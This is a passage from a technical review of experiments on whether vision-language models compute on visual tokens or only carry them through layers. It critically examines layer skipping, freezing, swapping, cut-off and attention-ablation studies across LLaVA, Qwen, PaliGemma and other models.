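Training may explain why OneVision differs from LLaVA-1.5. OneVision's language model was trained on 85 million image-text pairs and then on 22 million instruction examples, while LLaVA-1.5's was trained on only 665,000 examples. OneVision's layers therefore had far more data from which to learn operations for visual tokens. The two models also have different encoders and language models, so this is only a guess.

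Palacios and colleagues ran the same kind of test on text. On six text-only benchmarks, performance fell to nearly random when the tokens skipped just a few early layers. They suggest that early layers assemble words from the fragments the model receives as input, and that visual tokens don't require this step.

The suggestion is plausible, but the two experiments differ in more than the type of token. The question and the position that produces the answer still go through a layer when only the visual tokens skip it, but not when all the text does. Part of the collapse may come from this difference rather than from how the early layers treat words that the model only reads. A fairer comparison would replace the image with a written description and let only the description skip the early layers.

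### Fine-tuning only the middle layers

Palacios and colleagues also asked which layers have to change when a text model learns to use images. They repeated the second training stage of LLaVA-1.5-7B but updated only the connector and layers 6 to 16 of the language model. Across 20 benchmarks, this model reached 98.9% of the fully trained model's performance. Updating the other 21 layers instead reached 93.7%. In OneVision-4B, updating layers 8 to 25 reached 100.4%, and updating the other 18 layers reached 98.0%.

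The advantage of the middle layers was larger on benchmarks where the model depends more on the image, with a rank correlation of about 0.5. In LLaVA, however, some of the advantage is unrelated to images, because training the outer layers also reduced performance on text-only benchmarks to 91.7% of the fully trained model's, compared with 99.4% for the middle layers. In OneVision, both versions kept their text performance, so the gap between them is smaller but not confounded in this way.

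Even there, the experiment can't separate updating from reading. Training layers 8 to 25 could improve how they update the visual tokens, or it could improve how the text positions select information from those tokens and use it.

### Freezing visual tokens while text reads them

In *ShortV*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) froze the visual tokens in some layers, so that those layers no longer updated them. The layers still computed keys and values from the visual tokens, so the text tokens could still attend to them. To rank the layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B, they froze the visual tokens in one layer at a time and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. Then, without retraining, they froze the visual tokens together in the layers where this had changed the output least.

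| Layers frozen, of 32 | Share of average score kept | GQA accuracy | Share of the image's benefit on GQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 61.9% | 100% |
| 19 | 99.0% | 60.9% | 96% |
| 24 | 92.2% | 58.3% | 84% |
| 28 | 81.2% | 52.0% | 57% |

The last column takes as its zero the 39.1% that Palacios and colleagues measured for this model without an image.

A model keeps 99% of its performance with visual tokens frozen in 19 layers, but this is not strong evidence that the tokens only carry information. Counting from 0, fifteen of the frozen layers are layers 17 to 31, most of which come after the text tokens have taken in most of the visual information they use in this model. Updates to visual tokens there would hardly matter, whether the model computes on those tokens or only carries them. Only four frozen layers come earlier: 0, 2, 3 and 12. The visual tokens still received their normal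 updates in layers 1, 4 to 11 and 13 to 16, where any useful computation would most likely happen.

The rows with more frozen layers are more informative about the carrying account. With 28 layers frozen, the visual tokens changed in only four layers, yet the model kept more than half of the image's benefit on GQA. Much of what the text tokens need must therefore be available in visual vectors that have passed through very few of the language model's layers. The loss of the other 43% fits the computing account, but the losses in these rows have the same gap as the OneVision result, because frozen tokens also miss the common shift.

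Yuan and colleagues also tested the assumption behind the copying-head definition. When they froze the visual tokens in the 19 layers that turn them least, as measured by cosine similarity, the model scored 60.8 on MMBench. It scored 64.8 when they chose the layers by their effect on the output, and 58.4 when they chose them at random. They report that cosine similarity overrates the redundancy of shallow layers in particular, probably because a small early change affects every later layer. Freezing the text tokens in 19 layers reduced the score to 2.1, but this comparison has the same flaw as the text test described earlier, because it also froze the position that produces the answer.

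### Replacing updates with averages

Replacing updates with their average could close the gap left by skipping and freezing, because it keeps a common shift and removes everything specific to the image. Chowdhury and colleagues' Patch-to-Prune method comes close to this.

Each layer of their models has seven linear projections. Four belong to attention and produce the queries, the keys, the values and the final attention output. The other three belong to the feed-forward block. At image positions, the method replaces the output of each projection with its average over 100 examples. If ō is the average attention output and f̄ the average feed-forward output, a visual token x leaves the layer as

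x″ = x + ō + f̄

Every visual token in every image thus gets the same addition, which is exactly the common-shift claim imposed on the model.

However, the keys and values are averages too. If a text position gives the image a total attention weight of w in one head, and v̄ is the average value, that position receives w · v̄ from the image whether the picture shows a cat or a bus. This distorts attention less than knockout does, since the image can keep its usual share, but a drop in accuracy has the same two possible causes as in late entry. Using the averages ō and f̄ but keeping the real keys and values would have tested the updates alone.

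To find which layers tolerate the replacement, the researchers swept forward from the first layer and backward from the last. Each sweep stopped when accuracy on 100 validation questions fell below a chosen tolerance at two steps in a row. The final model used averages in the early and late layers found this way. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, roughly layers 14 to 21, in between, needed their real computation.

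With a tolerance of 3%, four models from the Qwen and LLaVA families kept about 94% of their accuracy on average and needed 55% less computation. The loss is larger than the tolerance, possibly because each sweep was checked separately. If the text can get the same information from the image in either early or late layers, each sweep alone would show little loss, but combining them would prevent the text from getting that information in either place.

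The method chose different layers for each benchmark, so the reduction in computation also shows how much of the network a task needs. On one part of WhatsUp, which asks about the spatial relation between two objects, Qwen2.5-VL-3B used 60% less computation and its accuracy went from 84.8% to 85.0%. On TextVQA, which requires reading text in photos, it used only 17% less computation, and its accuracy still fell from 77.3% to 72.5%. The other models also lost about 6 to 8 points on TextVQA. Reading text depends on small details in a few patches, and the model may need to access those patches in more layers than it does when judging where objects are. We can't tell from these results whether it also has to process the patches further.

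At a tolerance of 5%, Qwen2.5-VL-3B's accuracy on TextVQA fell sharply to 18.2%, although the reported amount of computation was the same as at 3%. Which layers the visual tokens skip can apparently matter more than how many they skip.

Chowdhury and colleagues also compared averages with other replacements in Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Zeros and random noise hurt accuracy sooner than averages did, especially on ScienceQA. Setting all of a layer's outputs to zero amounts to skipping the layer, at least for the visual tokens. The early layers therefore seem to add something that the model needs, even though it hardly differs between images. But zeros also change how much the text tokens attend to the image, which could explain part of the difference.

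A common shift might also explain why late entry at layer 4 lowered Qwen2.5-VL's score by 24 points, while averages in many early layers did little harm to models from the same family. Both interventions remove image-specific updates and keep image-specific content from reaching the text in the early layers, but only averages leave the usual shift in place. The two experiments used different tasks and partly different model sizes, so this comparison is suggestive at best.

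The researchers recovered some of the lost accuracy by adding small trainable adapters to the layers with averages in LLaVA-NeXT-7B and training them on only the 100 examples that had supplied the averages. At a tolerance of 3%, this raised TextVQA from 52.4% to 58.9%, close to the normal 60.1%, and CV-Bench, a test of spatial and three-dimensional vision, from 50.6% to 62.8%, above the normal 59.8%. The visual tokens in these layers still received only averages, so the model must have compensated elsewhere. This suggests that much of the original loss probably came from disrupting later computation rather than permanently losing information. However, the intact model was not trained on the benchmarks' own examples and might have improved too if it had been.

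### Why early layers seem dispensable and middle layers don't

One common explanation is that the model has to process the text of the question before it can extract the answer from the image. Choraria and colleagues compare this with how text models recall facts, where early layers determine the task, such as finding a capital, and later layers carry it out for a particular country. Hartman and colleagues propose a similar explanation in *Skip-It?* and add that a captioning prompt needs less of this early processing than a specific question.

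That explains why the text doesn't need *access* to the image in the early layers, but not why the visual tokens don't need their *updates* there. An update made at layer 2 stays in the residual stream, so a text position that attends to the token at layer 12 could use it. If a model still works when visual tokens enter late, either the early updates are unnecessary or the later layers can replace them.

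The vision encoder may explain why visual tokens can skip early layers. Krojer and colleagues suggest that the encoder lets visual tokens enter the language model in a state that text reaches only in the middle layers. If so, the early layers have little left to do on visual tokens. Encoder-free models would be a good test, because inserting visual tokens at a later layer should hurt their performance much more. Harwath and colleagues found that the first quarter of Gemma 4 12B works like an encoder, which fits this prediction.

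However, *The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM* (2026) reports that visual tokens change smoothly and at a uniform rate across the layers, while text tokens change most in the early ones. If the early layers change visual tokens about as much as later layers do, their updates must be dispensable for a reason other than their size. The updates could be mostly a shift shared by all visual tokens, or they could begin a process that the next layers can complete without them.

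The same paper compares ordinary models with models that give each layer its own projection of the encoder's features, so that no layer can build on what earlier layers did to the visual tokens. The ordinary models consistently performed better. This is the expected result if gradual refinement is useful, but the two designs also differ in how text gets access to the image.

A simpler explanation for the importance of the middle layers is that the text reads the image there. Late entry, skipping with knockout and Patch-to-Prune all block that reading, so all three would make the middle layers look important even if visual tokens never needed an update. Meta's Llama-3.2-Vision-90B shows that a model can depend heavily on its middle layers for vision even when its language layers never update the image features. Extra attention blocks between its language layers read those features from the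 encoder, and its text sequence contains no visual tokens. When Palacios and colleagues left only the blocks between layers 10 and 65 active, the model reached 103.5% of its normal performance. With only the blocks outside that range active, it reached 39.5%.

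## Swapping visual tokens between layers and cutting them off

Layer skipping removes updates to the visual tokens and, in most versions, the text's access to them as well. A swap between layers removes only the updates. The experimenter runs the model normally up to some layer, resets the visual tokens to their vectors from an earlier layer, and then runs the remaining layers. The text positions keep the information they have already taken from the visual tokens and can still attend to them. A cut-off removes the visual tokens entirely from a chosen layer onwards, so the text can no longer attend to them. Two papers from 2026 used swaps to argue that the layers of a language model hardly transform visual tokens.

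### Three measures of change

*Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?*, by Sambit Ghosh, R. Venkatesh Babu and Chirag Agarwal, begins with geometry. They ran LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on images from BLINK, a benchmark of visual perception, and computed three measures at each layer, separately for image and text tokens.

Matrix entropy describes how evenly a set of tokens spreads over the available directions. Put the token vectors in the rows of a matrix Z. Then ZZᵀ contains the dot product of every pair of tokens, and dividing it by its trace makes its eigenvalues λᵢ sum to 1. The entropy is

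S = −Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ

and eˢ is the effective rank. Four equally long tokens at right angles to each other have four eigenvalues of 1/4 and an effective rank of 4. If all four point the same way, the effective rank is 1.

Intrinsic dimension estimates how many directions a token differs from its near neighbours in. Tokens spread along a line have an intrinsic dimension of 1, even if the line curves through many directions.

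Trajectory curvature measures how much the direction of a token's update changes from one layer to the next. If vₗ = xₗ₊₁ − xₗ is the update to a token x at layer l, the curvature at that layer is the angle between vₗ and vₗ₋₁, averaged over all tokens. It is 0° when the layer moves each token in the same direction as the previous layer did.

All three measures settled after a short adjustment for image tokens but kept changing throughout the network for text tokens. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that later layers mainly preserve and refine the visual information. For most of the paper they describe the image tokens as settling "early", but in the conclusion they place this in the middle layers. The difference matters because skipping the middle layers does the most damage.

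None of the three measures would detect every important change. A layer can rotate all the tokens together, or change which of them resemble each other, without affecting the entropy. Suppose an image has four patches: a red cup, a red book, a blue cup and a blue book. At layer 5, the two red patches share one direction and the two blue ones share another. By layer 10, the two cups share a direction and so do the two books. The patches are now grouped by object instead of colour, but the effective rank is 2 at both layers. Constant curvature is not a reliable sign of stability either. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two unrelated updates are nearly always at about 90° to each other, so a token that receives a large, unrelated update at every layer also has a flat curvature profile.

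The contrast with text may be partly due to the first token. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs are Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2025) reports that in text models the first token's vector can suddenly become a thousand to ten thousand times longer, at which point the entropy of the whole sequence collapses. Thirty text tokens whose vectors have equal length and are at right angles to each other have an entropy of 3.4. If one vector becomes a thousand times longer, the entropy drops to almost 0, even though the other 29 haven't changed. If the text set in Ghosh and colleagues' experiment included the first token, some of the swings in the text curves could come from it.

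*The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM* uses a different measure, centred kernel alignment, which checks whether tokens that resemble each other at one layer also do so at another. It also ignores rotation, but it would detect the regrouping of the cups and books. By this measure, visual tokens in a model built on Qwen2.5-0.5B changed most in the later layers. This differs from what Ghosh and colleagues found, but their models are much larger, so the results don't directly contradict each other.

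### Early image vectors with later text

Ghosh and colleagues then tested whether the changes affect the output. Using the same image throughout, they combined the image vectors from layer a with the text vectors from a later layer b and passed this hybrid state through the layers after b. For captions, they converted the hybrid's output and the model's normal output into sentence embeddings, which are vectors that summarise a text's meaning, and measured their cosine similarity. For questions, they counted how often the two answers matched exactly.

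In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, caption similarity stayed close to 1.0 no matter how many layers separated a and b. LLaVA-1.5-7B and InternVL3-8B gave similar results, and the answers to questions also changed little. When the researchers used early text vectors with later image vectors, the output got steadily worse as the gap grew. They call the image vectors functionally interchangeable across layers, but add that this doesn't make them redundant.

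The flat curve is weaker evidence than it looks, because wide gaps are possible only late in the network. Qwen2.5-VL-7B has 28 layers, so image vectors that are 20 layers old can be swapped in only at layer 20 or later, when the text tokens have already attended to the image many times. The widest gaps therefore remove the most updates but leave the fewest layers in which the swap can affect the text. Swapping vectors from the first layers into layer 10 or 12 is a more demanding test. Ghosh and colleagues' heatmaps include such swaps, and similarity was high there too, which is better evidence for the carrying account than the flat curve.

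Even then, the caption's words may have had access to normal visual tokens. If the swap left the stored keys and values of the layers before b in place, each new word could attend to fully updated visual tokens in those layers.

The similarity score is also coarse. Captions describing two dogs and three dogs on a sofa have nearly the same sentence embedding, so the layers might add counts or object positions without changing the score much. The comparison with text has the same flaw as the earlier experiments that skipped or froze text, because it sets back the position that produces the answer.

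### Removing visual tokens from a chosen layer

In the cut-off test, Ghosh and colleagues deleted all visual tokens after a chosen layer, kept the text positions as they were, and compared three kinds of output on the same images. Single-token multiple-choice answers got gradually worse as the cut moved earlier. Answers that had to include both the option and its full text degraded more. Captions were the most sensitive and came close to normal only when the visual tokens stayed in place until the later layers. LLaVA's captions recovered best and InternVL's worst.

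The scoring partly explains this ranking, because a model can sometimes guess a single letter correctly but almost never a full string. But the result also fits Kaduri and colleagues' finding that a model retrieves details from the image as it writes a description.

The content of the question matters as much as the form of the answer. In *Vision Function Layer in Multimodal LLMs*, Shi, Yu and Yang (2025) removed visual tokens from the last layers of several models. The table gives their scores for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. ChartQA has questions about charts.

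| Layers without visual tokens, of 28 | ScienceQA | POPE | CV-Bench | TextVQA | ChartQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2 | 86.1 | 80.8 | 82.8 | 83.2 |
| Last 4 | 87.4 | 86.3 | 81.0 | 74.1 | 82.7 |
| Last 8 | 87.4 | 86.2 | 80.6 | 15.3 | 20.5 |
| Last 12 | 87.2 | 79.5 | 69.1 | 13.8 | 17.4 |

Removing the visual tokens from the last eight layers didn't affect the model's ability to recognise objects, but it almost destroyed its ability to read text. A researcher who tested only on POPE and ScienceQA would have concluded that the model doesn't need the image in those layers.

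Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Token Pruning is Worse than Random*, call the layer after which all visual tokens can be removed the "information horizon". In LLaVA-1.5-7B it was layer 16 for the general benchmark MME and layer 24 for TextVQA. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B it was about layer 20 for general questions and layer 27 for reading text. Two other papers found similar depths. *HiDrop* (2026) reports that removing the tokens from LLaVA-1.5-7B after layer 24 caused almost no loss, but performance collapsed when they were removed in shallow or middle layers. In *VisiPruner* (2025), removing them from layer 26 onwards lowered GQA accuracy only from 61.95 to 61.91.

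The name "information horizon" is misleading because of how Wu and colleagues measure information. At a given layer, they removed every visual token except one and recorded the probability of the correct answer. Then they removed that one too and subtracted the new probability. A token scores 0 if its content has already been copied into the text tokens, even if it still holds everything it held before. At the horizon, the text tokens stop depending on the visual tokens, which may still be intact.

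### Available tokens and updated tokens

A cut-off tests whether the text still needs access to the visual tokens, but it can't show whether the model needed to update them. If a caption fails after a cut at layer 15, the missing tokens may have contained what layers 1 to 14 computed, or only what the connector delivered. Ghosh and colleagues write about the "depth of image-token processing" that a task requires, but they varied how many layers the tokens remained available for. In Llama-3.2-Vision-90B, for example, the language layers read the image features up to a late layer but never update them.

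Captions got worse when visual tokens were removed from the later layers, so the text tokens were apparently still using them there. Captions hardly changed when the same layers received early versions of the visual tokens. Together, the two experiments suggest that, for captions at the level of detail a sentence embedding captures, the later layers need the image but can do without most of the updates to its tokens. This is some of the better evidence for the carrying account. However, deleting hundreds of tokens also disturbs attention, so the captions could have got worse for reasons other than missing content.

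### Answers with long reasoning

Ghosh and colleagues also asked whether a model can make up for lost visual tokens by reasoning in words. They tested LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B on M3CoT, a set of visual questions that take several steps to answer. The models either answered at once or first wrote a summary, a caption and a chain of reasoning. Early cuts damaged the captions most, the reasoning less and the summaries least. With very early cuts, the models answered more accurately when they didn't reason first. The final answer sometimes stayed correct even though the explanation before it had become worse.

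Their explanation is that the model has to consult the image again at each reasoning step. *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning* (Sammani and Deligiannis, 2026) tested this on eight newer models by removing the visual tokens either from only the last layers or from every layer once the model had generated a certain number of tokens. These are the scores for Qwen3-VL-8B, which has 36 layers. WeMath and LogicVista test mathematical and logical reasoning, MMStar is a mixed benchmark, and HallusionBench tests whether illusions or false assumptions mislead the model.

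| Visual tokens removed | WeMath | LogicVista | MMStar | HallusionBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 72.3 | 50.9 | 68.0 | 73.8 |
| From the last 5 layers | 73.1 | 47.5 | 67.5 | 73.5 |
| From the last 10 layers | 70.5 | 40.0 | 64.5 | 71.3 |
| From the last 15 layers | 52.1 | 26.1 | 57.2 | 68.9 |
| After 50 generated tokens | 64.6 | 34.4 | 64.2 | 73.9 |
| After 200 generated tokens | 71.7 | 49.1 | 68.0 | 73.9 |

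The model needed the image mostly at the start of its answer. After 200 tokens it had presumably written down much of what it needed, and it could continue from its own text. But the last row overstates this, because removing the image can't affect an answer that has already ended. On HallusionBench, Sammani and Deligiannis could count an average of 53.5% of the prompt as removed after 50 tokens but only 1.3% after 200, probably because most answers had ended by then.

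The rows for the last layers show that even these newer models depend on visual tokens until late in the network for logical reasoning. Scores on LogicVista fell 11 points when the last ten layers had no visual tokens. In a 36-layer model, those layers come after the first 26.

### What fine-tuning restores

If a model fails when its visual tokens are cut off early, it may need those tokens in later layers, or it may never have been trained to extract the image information sooner. To test this, Ghosh and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B with the visual tokens cut off at different depths. They used LoRA, which trains small added matrices, and distillation, with the intact model's outputs as targets.

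Fine-tuning brought most of the cut models close to the original's performance on Flickr8k, a set of captioned photos, except after very early cuts. It helped much less on ChartQA without answer options. Fine-tuning also made the models' outputs depend less on the method for choosing each next word.

The captions suggest that the early layers' visual tokens already contain enough information for a general description, and that text positions can learn to collect that information sooner. Some of the improvement may come from the model learning the typical style of Flickr8k captions, which doesn't require the image.

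The weaker recovery on ChartQA has at least three possible causes. The early visual tokens may not yet hold the chart's values in a usable form, as we would expect if the model computes on visual tokens. The tokens may already hold the values, but the model may need more layers of text processing to find the right bar, read its label and compare it with another. Or the score may be too strict to show partial recovery, since an answer of 41 gets no credit when the original model said 42. Ghosh and colleagues favour a mixture of the first and third. A swap could help to decide between the first two. If the model could still read a chart when its later layers were given early image vectors, the updates to those vectors would be unnecessary, and the need for more text processing would be the more likely cause.

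### Early image vectors in the last layers of PaliGemma

Shanbhag and colleagues did a similar swap on PaliGemma-3B. For each of 100 to 200 photos, they asked "How many objects are in the image?" and stored the vectors from layers 2 to 4. In a second run on the same photo, they wrote these vectors over the ones in layers 15 to 17, the last three of the model's 18 layers (counting from 0). They did this once for the 1,024 image positions and once for the text positions.

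They measured the effect by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If p is the normal probability of each possible next word and q its probability after the swap, the divergence is

D = Σ p ln(p/q)

It is 0 when nothing changes. The table gives the averages for the three models tested, always with early vectors in the last three layers.

| Model | Layers | Image vectors swapped | Text vectors swapped |
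|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma-3B | 18 | 0.20 | 34.23 |
| PaliGemma2-10B | 42 | 0.28 | 40.89 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 28 | 0.01 | 11.36 |

A divergence of 0.20 can be large enough to change the answer. For example, the probability of "two" could fall from 70% to 39% while that of "three" rises from 30% to 61%. The same divergence could also mean that an answer's probability falls from 100% to 82%. The paper's question asks for a count, so a change from "two" to "three" would matter.

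The text figure is so large mainly because the swapped positions include the last one, whose final vector the model turns into the next word. Overwriting that vector with one from layer 4 destroys the output directly, regardless of how much the other text tokens change with depth. A divergence of 34 means the model's normal answer is left with a probability of around one in a quadrillion. A fairer comparison would swap the question's tokens and leave the last position alone.

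Shanbhag and colleagues conclude that visual representations undergo "little to no transformation across layers", but several of their own results are evidence against this. The cosine similarity between neighbouring layers falls to about 0.91, a turn of 24° in a single layer. An update at right angles to the token would have to be almost half as long as the token to turn it that far. The updates to visual tokens also grow steeply in layers 15 to 17. The paper labels layers 11 to 18 "transformation layers" and describes the visual tokens there as increasingly restructured.

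The middle-layer swap also fits poorly with the conclusion that the visual tokens never changed. Putting the early image vectors into the middle layers gave an average divergence of 0.89, more than four times as high as in the final layers. A divergence of that size would lower the probability of an answer from 100% to about 41%. The vectors in the middle-layer swap had missed fewer updates than those in the late swap, so the divergence should have been smaller if it depended only on the number of missed updates. The results make more sense if the text tokens draw information from the visual tokens in the middle layers and draw little from them in the final layers. Shanbhag and colleagues instead take the small divergence in the final layers as confirmation that the visual tokens never changed.

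The paper reports that attention from the last position to the image peaks at layer 16. If that position still takes information from the image there, the late swap is a more serious test, but attention weights alone don't prove that it does. The reported average of 0.0013 per visual token also can't be right if there are 1,024 visual tokens, because the weights add up to at most 1 and their average therefore can't exceed 0.00098.

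Results were stranger in the larger PaliGemma2-10B, where the researchers also measured the logit of the correct answer on 82 photos. Replacing the image vectors in the last four layers with those from layers 2 to 6 raised this logit from 12.84 to 16.35. The paper presents this as a sign that early visual tokens are stable and usable, but swapping in stable tokens should have left the logit unchanged. The same swap with text vectors lowered the logit by 16.70, while text vectors from the middle of the network, layers 18 to 22, lowered it by only 0.21. That is a smaller change than the image swap caused, so the sharp contrast between image and text depends on which layers are compared. The normal run's loss of 12.26 also casts doubt on the measure. If this loss refers to the same answer, the model gave that answer a probability of about five in a million before any swap.

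### The missing control with a different image

Replacing a late layer's image vectors with early ones may do no harm, either because the updates the early vectors lack are unimportant or because the text tokens no longer take information from the image. To rule out the second explanation, an experimenter can insert the tokens of a different image at the same layer. These should come from the same depth as the tokens they replace, so that only the content differs. *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) uses such swaps to locate visual functions and notes that they also keep the vectors at their usual scale, so a changed answer reflects the new content and not a numerical disturbance.

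The two swaps can then be read together:

| Tokens of a different image | Early tokens of the same image | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Answer stays the same | Answer stays the same | The text no longer depends on the image here, so the test says nothing about updates |
| Answer changes | Answer stays the same | The text reads the image here and doesn't need the missing updates |
| Answer changes | Answer changes | The text needs something the layers added, which could still be a common shift |

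Neither Ghosh and colleagues nor Shanbhag and colleagues ran this control. Both groups always combined vectors from the same image, so the results of their late swaps could fit either of the first two rows. The cut-off test partly makes up for this for Ghosh and colleagues' captions, but the PaliGemma experiments include no comparable test.

The case in the first row is probably common. Salazar and colleagues exchanged the visual tokens of paired photos and found that swaps after the middle layers no longer changed answers about relations between objects. In another experiment, they gave the model an image of pure noise and, at every layer, inserted the text vectors from a run with the real photo. The model recovered the correct answer, even on tasks where it normally reads directly from the image. If noise at the image positions is harmless once the text vectors contain the information,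 slightly outdated visual tokens will be harmless too.

Swapping in visual tokens from a different image can change the answer, however. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) studies images that conflict with what a model would expect. Replacing all the vectors at one layer with those from a run on an ordinary image changed 60 to 84% of answers from what the image showed to what the model would expect. Replacing only the vectors at image positions produced nearly all of this effect in LLaVA models and 70% of it in Qwen2-VL, while replacing only those at text positions changed at most 2% of answers. Nearly all the relevant information was therefore still at the image positions at that layer, so swapping in the same image's tokens from an early layer would have been a real test of whether the model computes on them.

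Shi and colleagues mapped where such a test would be possible in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They made pairs of images that differed in one respect, such as the number of objects or the position of one object. During generation, they replaced the visual tokens' stored keys and values at a single layer with those from the other image and left all other layers unchanged.

The effects were concentrated in a few layers. Swapping layer 12 changed 87.4% of counts. Swapping layer 18 always moved the model's box for an object to its location in the other image, and swapping layer 22 changed 92.8% of the words the model read. Recognising objects depended mostly on the first ten layers, with some effect later. The exact layers are somewhat uncertain, because the paper's introduction places counting in layers 14 to 16. The tasks were also scored differently, since a new answer for location or recognition had to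 match the other image, while any change in the output was enough for counts and words.

For this model, swapping early image vectors into layer 20 would thus be a poor test of locating objects but a good test of reading words. The same swap at layer 17 would be a good test of both. Ghosh and colleagues studied the same model and could have drawn firmer conclusions with tasks matched to these layers.

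### How high similarity can hide a decisive change

The case for unchanging visual tokens also rests on cosine similarity, which can be close to 1 even when a layer reverses the one feature that a question depends on. Suppose a visual token is (100, 1) before a layer and (100, −1) after it. The cosine similarity is 0.9998 because the large first number accounts for almost all of it. If a later layer's key matrix picks out only the second number, the key changes from 1 to −1, and a text position whose query matched the old key will no longer attend to this token.

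Real models have such dominant numbers. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) found that in text models, one to five dimensions out of hundreds determined most of the variation in cosine similarity in the later layers. In the extreme cases, BERT and XLNet, removing a single dimension made the new similarities almost unrelated to the old ones. Similarity between layers can also be high just because the updates are short compared with the vectors they are added to, as *Deja Vu* (2023) shows for Meta's OPT text models.

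A token's content can change between layers while its vectors remain similar overall. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) trained one sparse autoencoder on all the layers of a text model, so that every layer shared one dictionary of features. Neighbouring layers had similar vectors, and over millions of tokens many features appeared at several layers. But within a single prompt, a much larger share of the features were active at only one layer. None of these papers shows the same for visual tokens, but the result is a reason not to infer stable content from stable directions.

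*The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM* provides more direct evidence for visual tokens through a filtering experiment. It arranged the tokens in their original grid and removed only the highest spatial frequencies, which are the sharpest differences between neighbouring patches, in one quarter of the network at a time. The coarse structure of the image stayed in place. Scores on general knowledge questions were largely unaffected, but scores for reading text and charts fell clearly, most of all when the filter was in either of the two middle quarters. Fine differences between neighbouring tokens can therefore decide an answer even though they are a small part of what the tokens contain.

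The same paper reports that these high frequencies become stronger through the early and middle layers, which would fit the view that the model computes on visual tokens. But the filter removes all fine detail, whether the layers added it or the encoder supplied it. The filter harmed the comparison model much less, where each layer gets its own projection of the encoder's features. That suggests the ordinary model relies on detail its layers built up, though the two models also learned to use the image differently.

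Large changes to visual tokens, like small ones, can be misleading about how much those changes affect the output. PaliGemma-3B makes some of its largest updates to visual tokens in the last three layers, but replacing the updated vectors there with vectors from layers 2 to 4 affected its output less than the same replacement in the middle layers.

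## Switching off attention and feed-forward updates on visual tokens

Skipping, freezing and swapping remove everything a layer adds to the visual tokens, so they can't show whether information has to pass between these tokens or whether processing each one on its own is enough. Several groups have therefore removed the attention and feed-forward updates separately, while still letting the text attend to the image.

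### One update at a time

In each layer, a visual token x receives an attention output a and a feed-forward output f:

x″ = x + a + f

With attention updates switched off, the token leaves the layer as x + f. With feed-forward updates switched off, it leaves as x + a. With both off, it stays x, as in the freezing experiments. *From Inheritance to Saturation* (2026) gives the full equations for this last case.

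Removing a mainly tests exchange between tokens, and removing f tests private change within each token. But a visual token also attends to itself, so removing a takes out the contribution from the token's own vector as well as those from other tokens. It also changes f, because the feed-forward block computes f from x + a.

As with late entry, it matters whether the experimenter switches off the updates in a trained model or trains a model without them. Switching them off also disrupts the later layers. Training without them avoids this but produces a different model, which may have learned another way to do the same task.

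### Attention between patches in documents and charts

In *Streamline Without Sacrifice*, Wu, Lu and Liu (2025) followed the style of LLaVA-NeXT to train six language models on images. LLaVA-NeXT represents a large image with up to five sets of 576 visual tokens. After training, they blocked attention among the visual tokens from a chosen layer onward. They tested the models on five benchmarks about documents, charts, infographics and text in photos, where small details matter.

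They also trained versions of the Vicuna-7B model without this attention. Each visual token still received its own value vector, as if it attended only to itself, so the change removed little besides the exchange of information between visual tokens. The table gives each version's average score as a percentage of the normal model's, and includes two replacements, described below, that need less compute.

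| Change to the visual tokens in Vicuna-7B | From layer 0 | From layer 12 | From layer 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attention among them, finished model | 62.7% | 94.5% | 100.2% |
| No attention among them, trained that way | 87.2% | 99.3% | 99.9% |
| Small network in place of both updates | 65.1% | 99.3% | 100.4% |
| Small network guided by proxy tokens | 88.9% | 101.0% | 102.4% |

This model can evidently read documents without exchange among visual tokens in its second half. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, which has the same language model, the experiments on information horizons found that answering questions about text in photos requires the visual tokens until about layer 24. If that also holds here, the text positions still read from the visual tokens for several layers after exchange among those tokens becomes unnecessary. The exchange would then be unnecessary even while the text is still using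 the image.

Exchange between visual tokens matters much more in the first 12 layers. Blocking it everywhere in the finished model cut the score on DocVQA, a set of questions about scanned documents, from 68.0 to 35.8. Training the model without this attention brought the score back to 57.5, so some of the drop came from disrupting a model that had been trained to use it. The remaining loss of more than 10 points suggests that the early layers combine information from different patches in a way the rest of the model couldn't learn to replace, at least with the same training. TextVQA fell only from 62.1 to 58.3, perhaps because reading a few words in a photo requires less combining than reading a page of text.

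How early the updates can be switched off without lowering the score depends on the language model. The 7- and 13-billion-parameter Vicuna models kept their full score when updates were switched off from the middle layers onward, but Qwen2-7B did so only when they were switched off in just the last quarter of the layers. Wu and colleagues did not investigate why. Text tokens in Qwen models may keep taking information from the image until later layers, as the removal experiments on Qwen2.5-VL suggest.

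### A cheaper replacement

Without any attention among visual tokens, the Vicuna model still needed 82% of its normal operations to process the prompt, because the feed-forward blocks account for most of the computation on each token. Wu and colleagues therefore also tried removing the feed-forward updates, which keeps the visual tokens constant through the layers. They write that this "severely degrades the performance" but don't give a score.

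Instead, they replaced both updates with a small network that processes each visual token by itself. It has 9.44 million parameters per layer, compared with about 202 million in a Vicuna-7B layer. From layer 12 onwards this worked as well as removing attention alone, but from layer 0 the score fell to 65.1%. The version that kept the original feed-forward blocks scored 87.2%, also without any exchange between visual tokens, so those blocks were doing something useful for the visual tokens that the small network didn't learn.

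Their final method, ProxyV, restores some exchange of information between visual tokens with little computation. It shrinks each 24-by-24 grid of visual tokens to a 6-by-6 grid of proxy tokens. In each layer, the 36 proxies attend to one another, to all the original visual tokens and to the text, and then pass through the layer's large feed-forward block. A small network updates each original token using the proxy for its 4-by-4 neighbourhood. The original tokens never act as attention queries or pass through that block.

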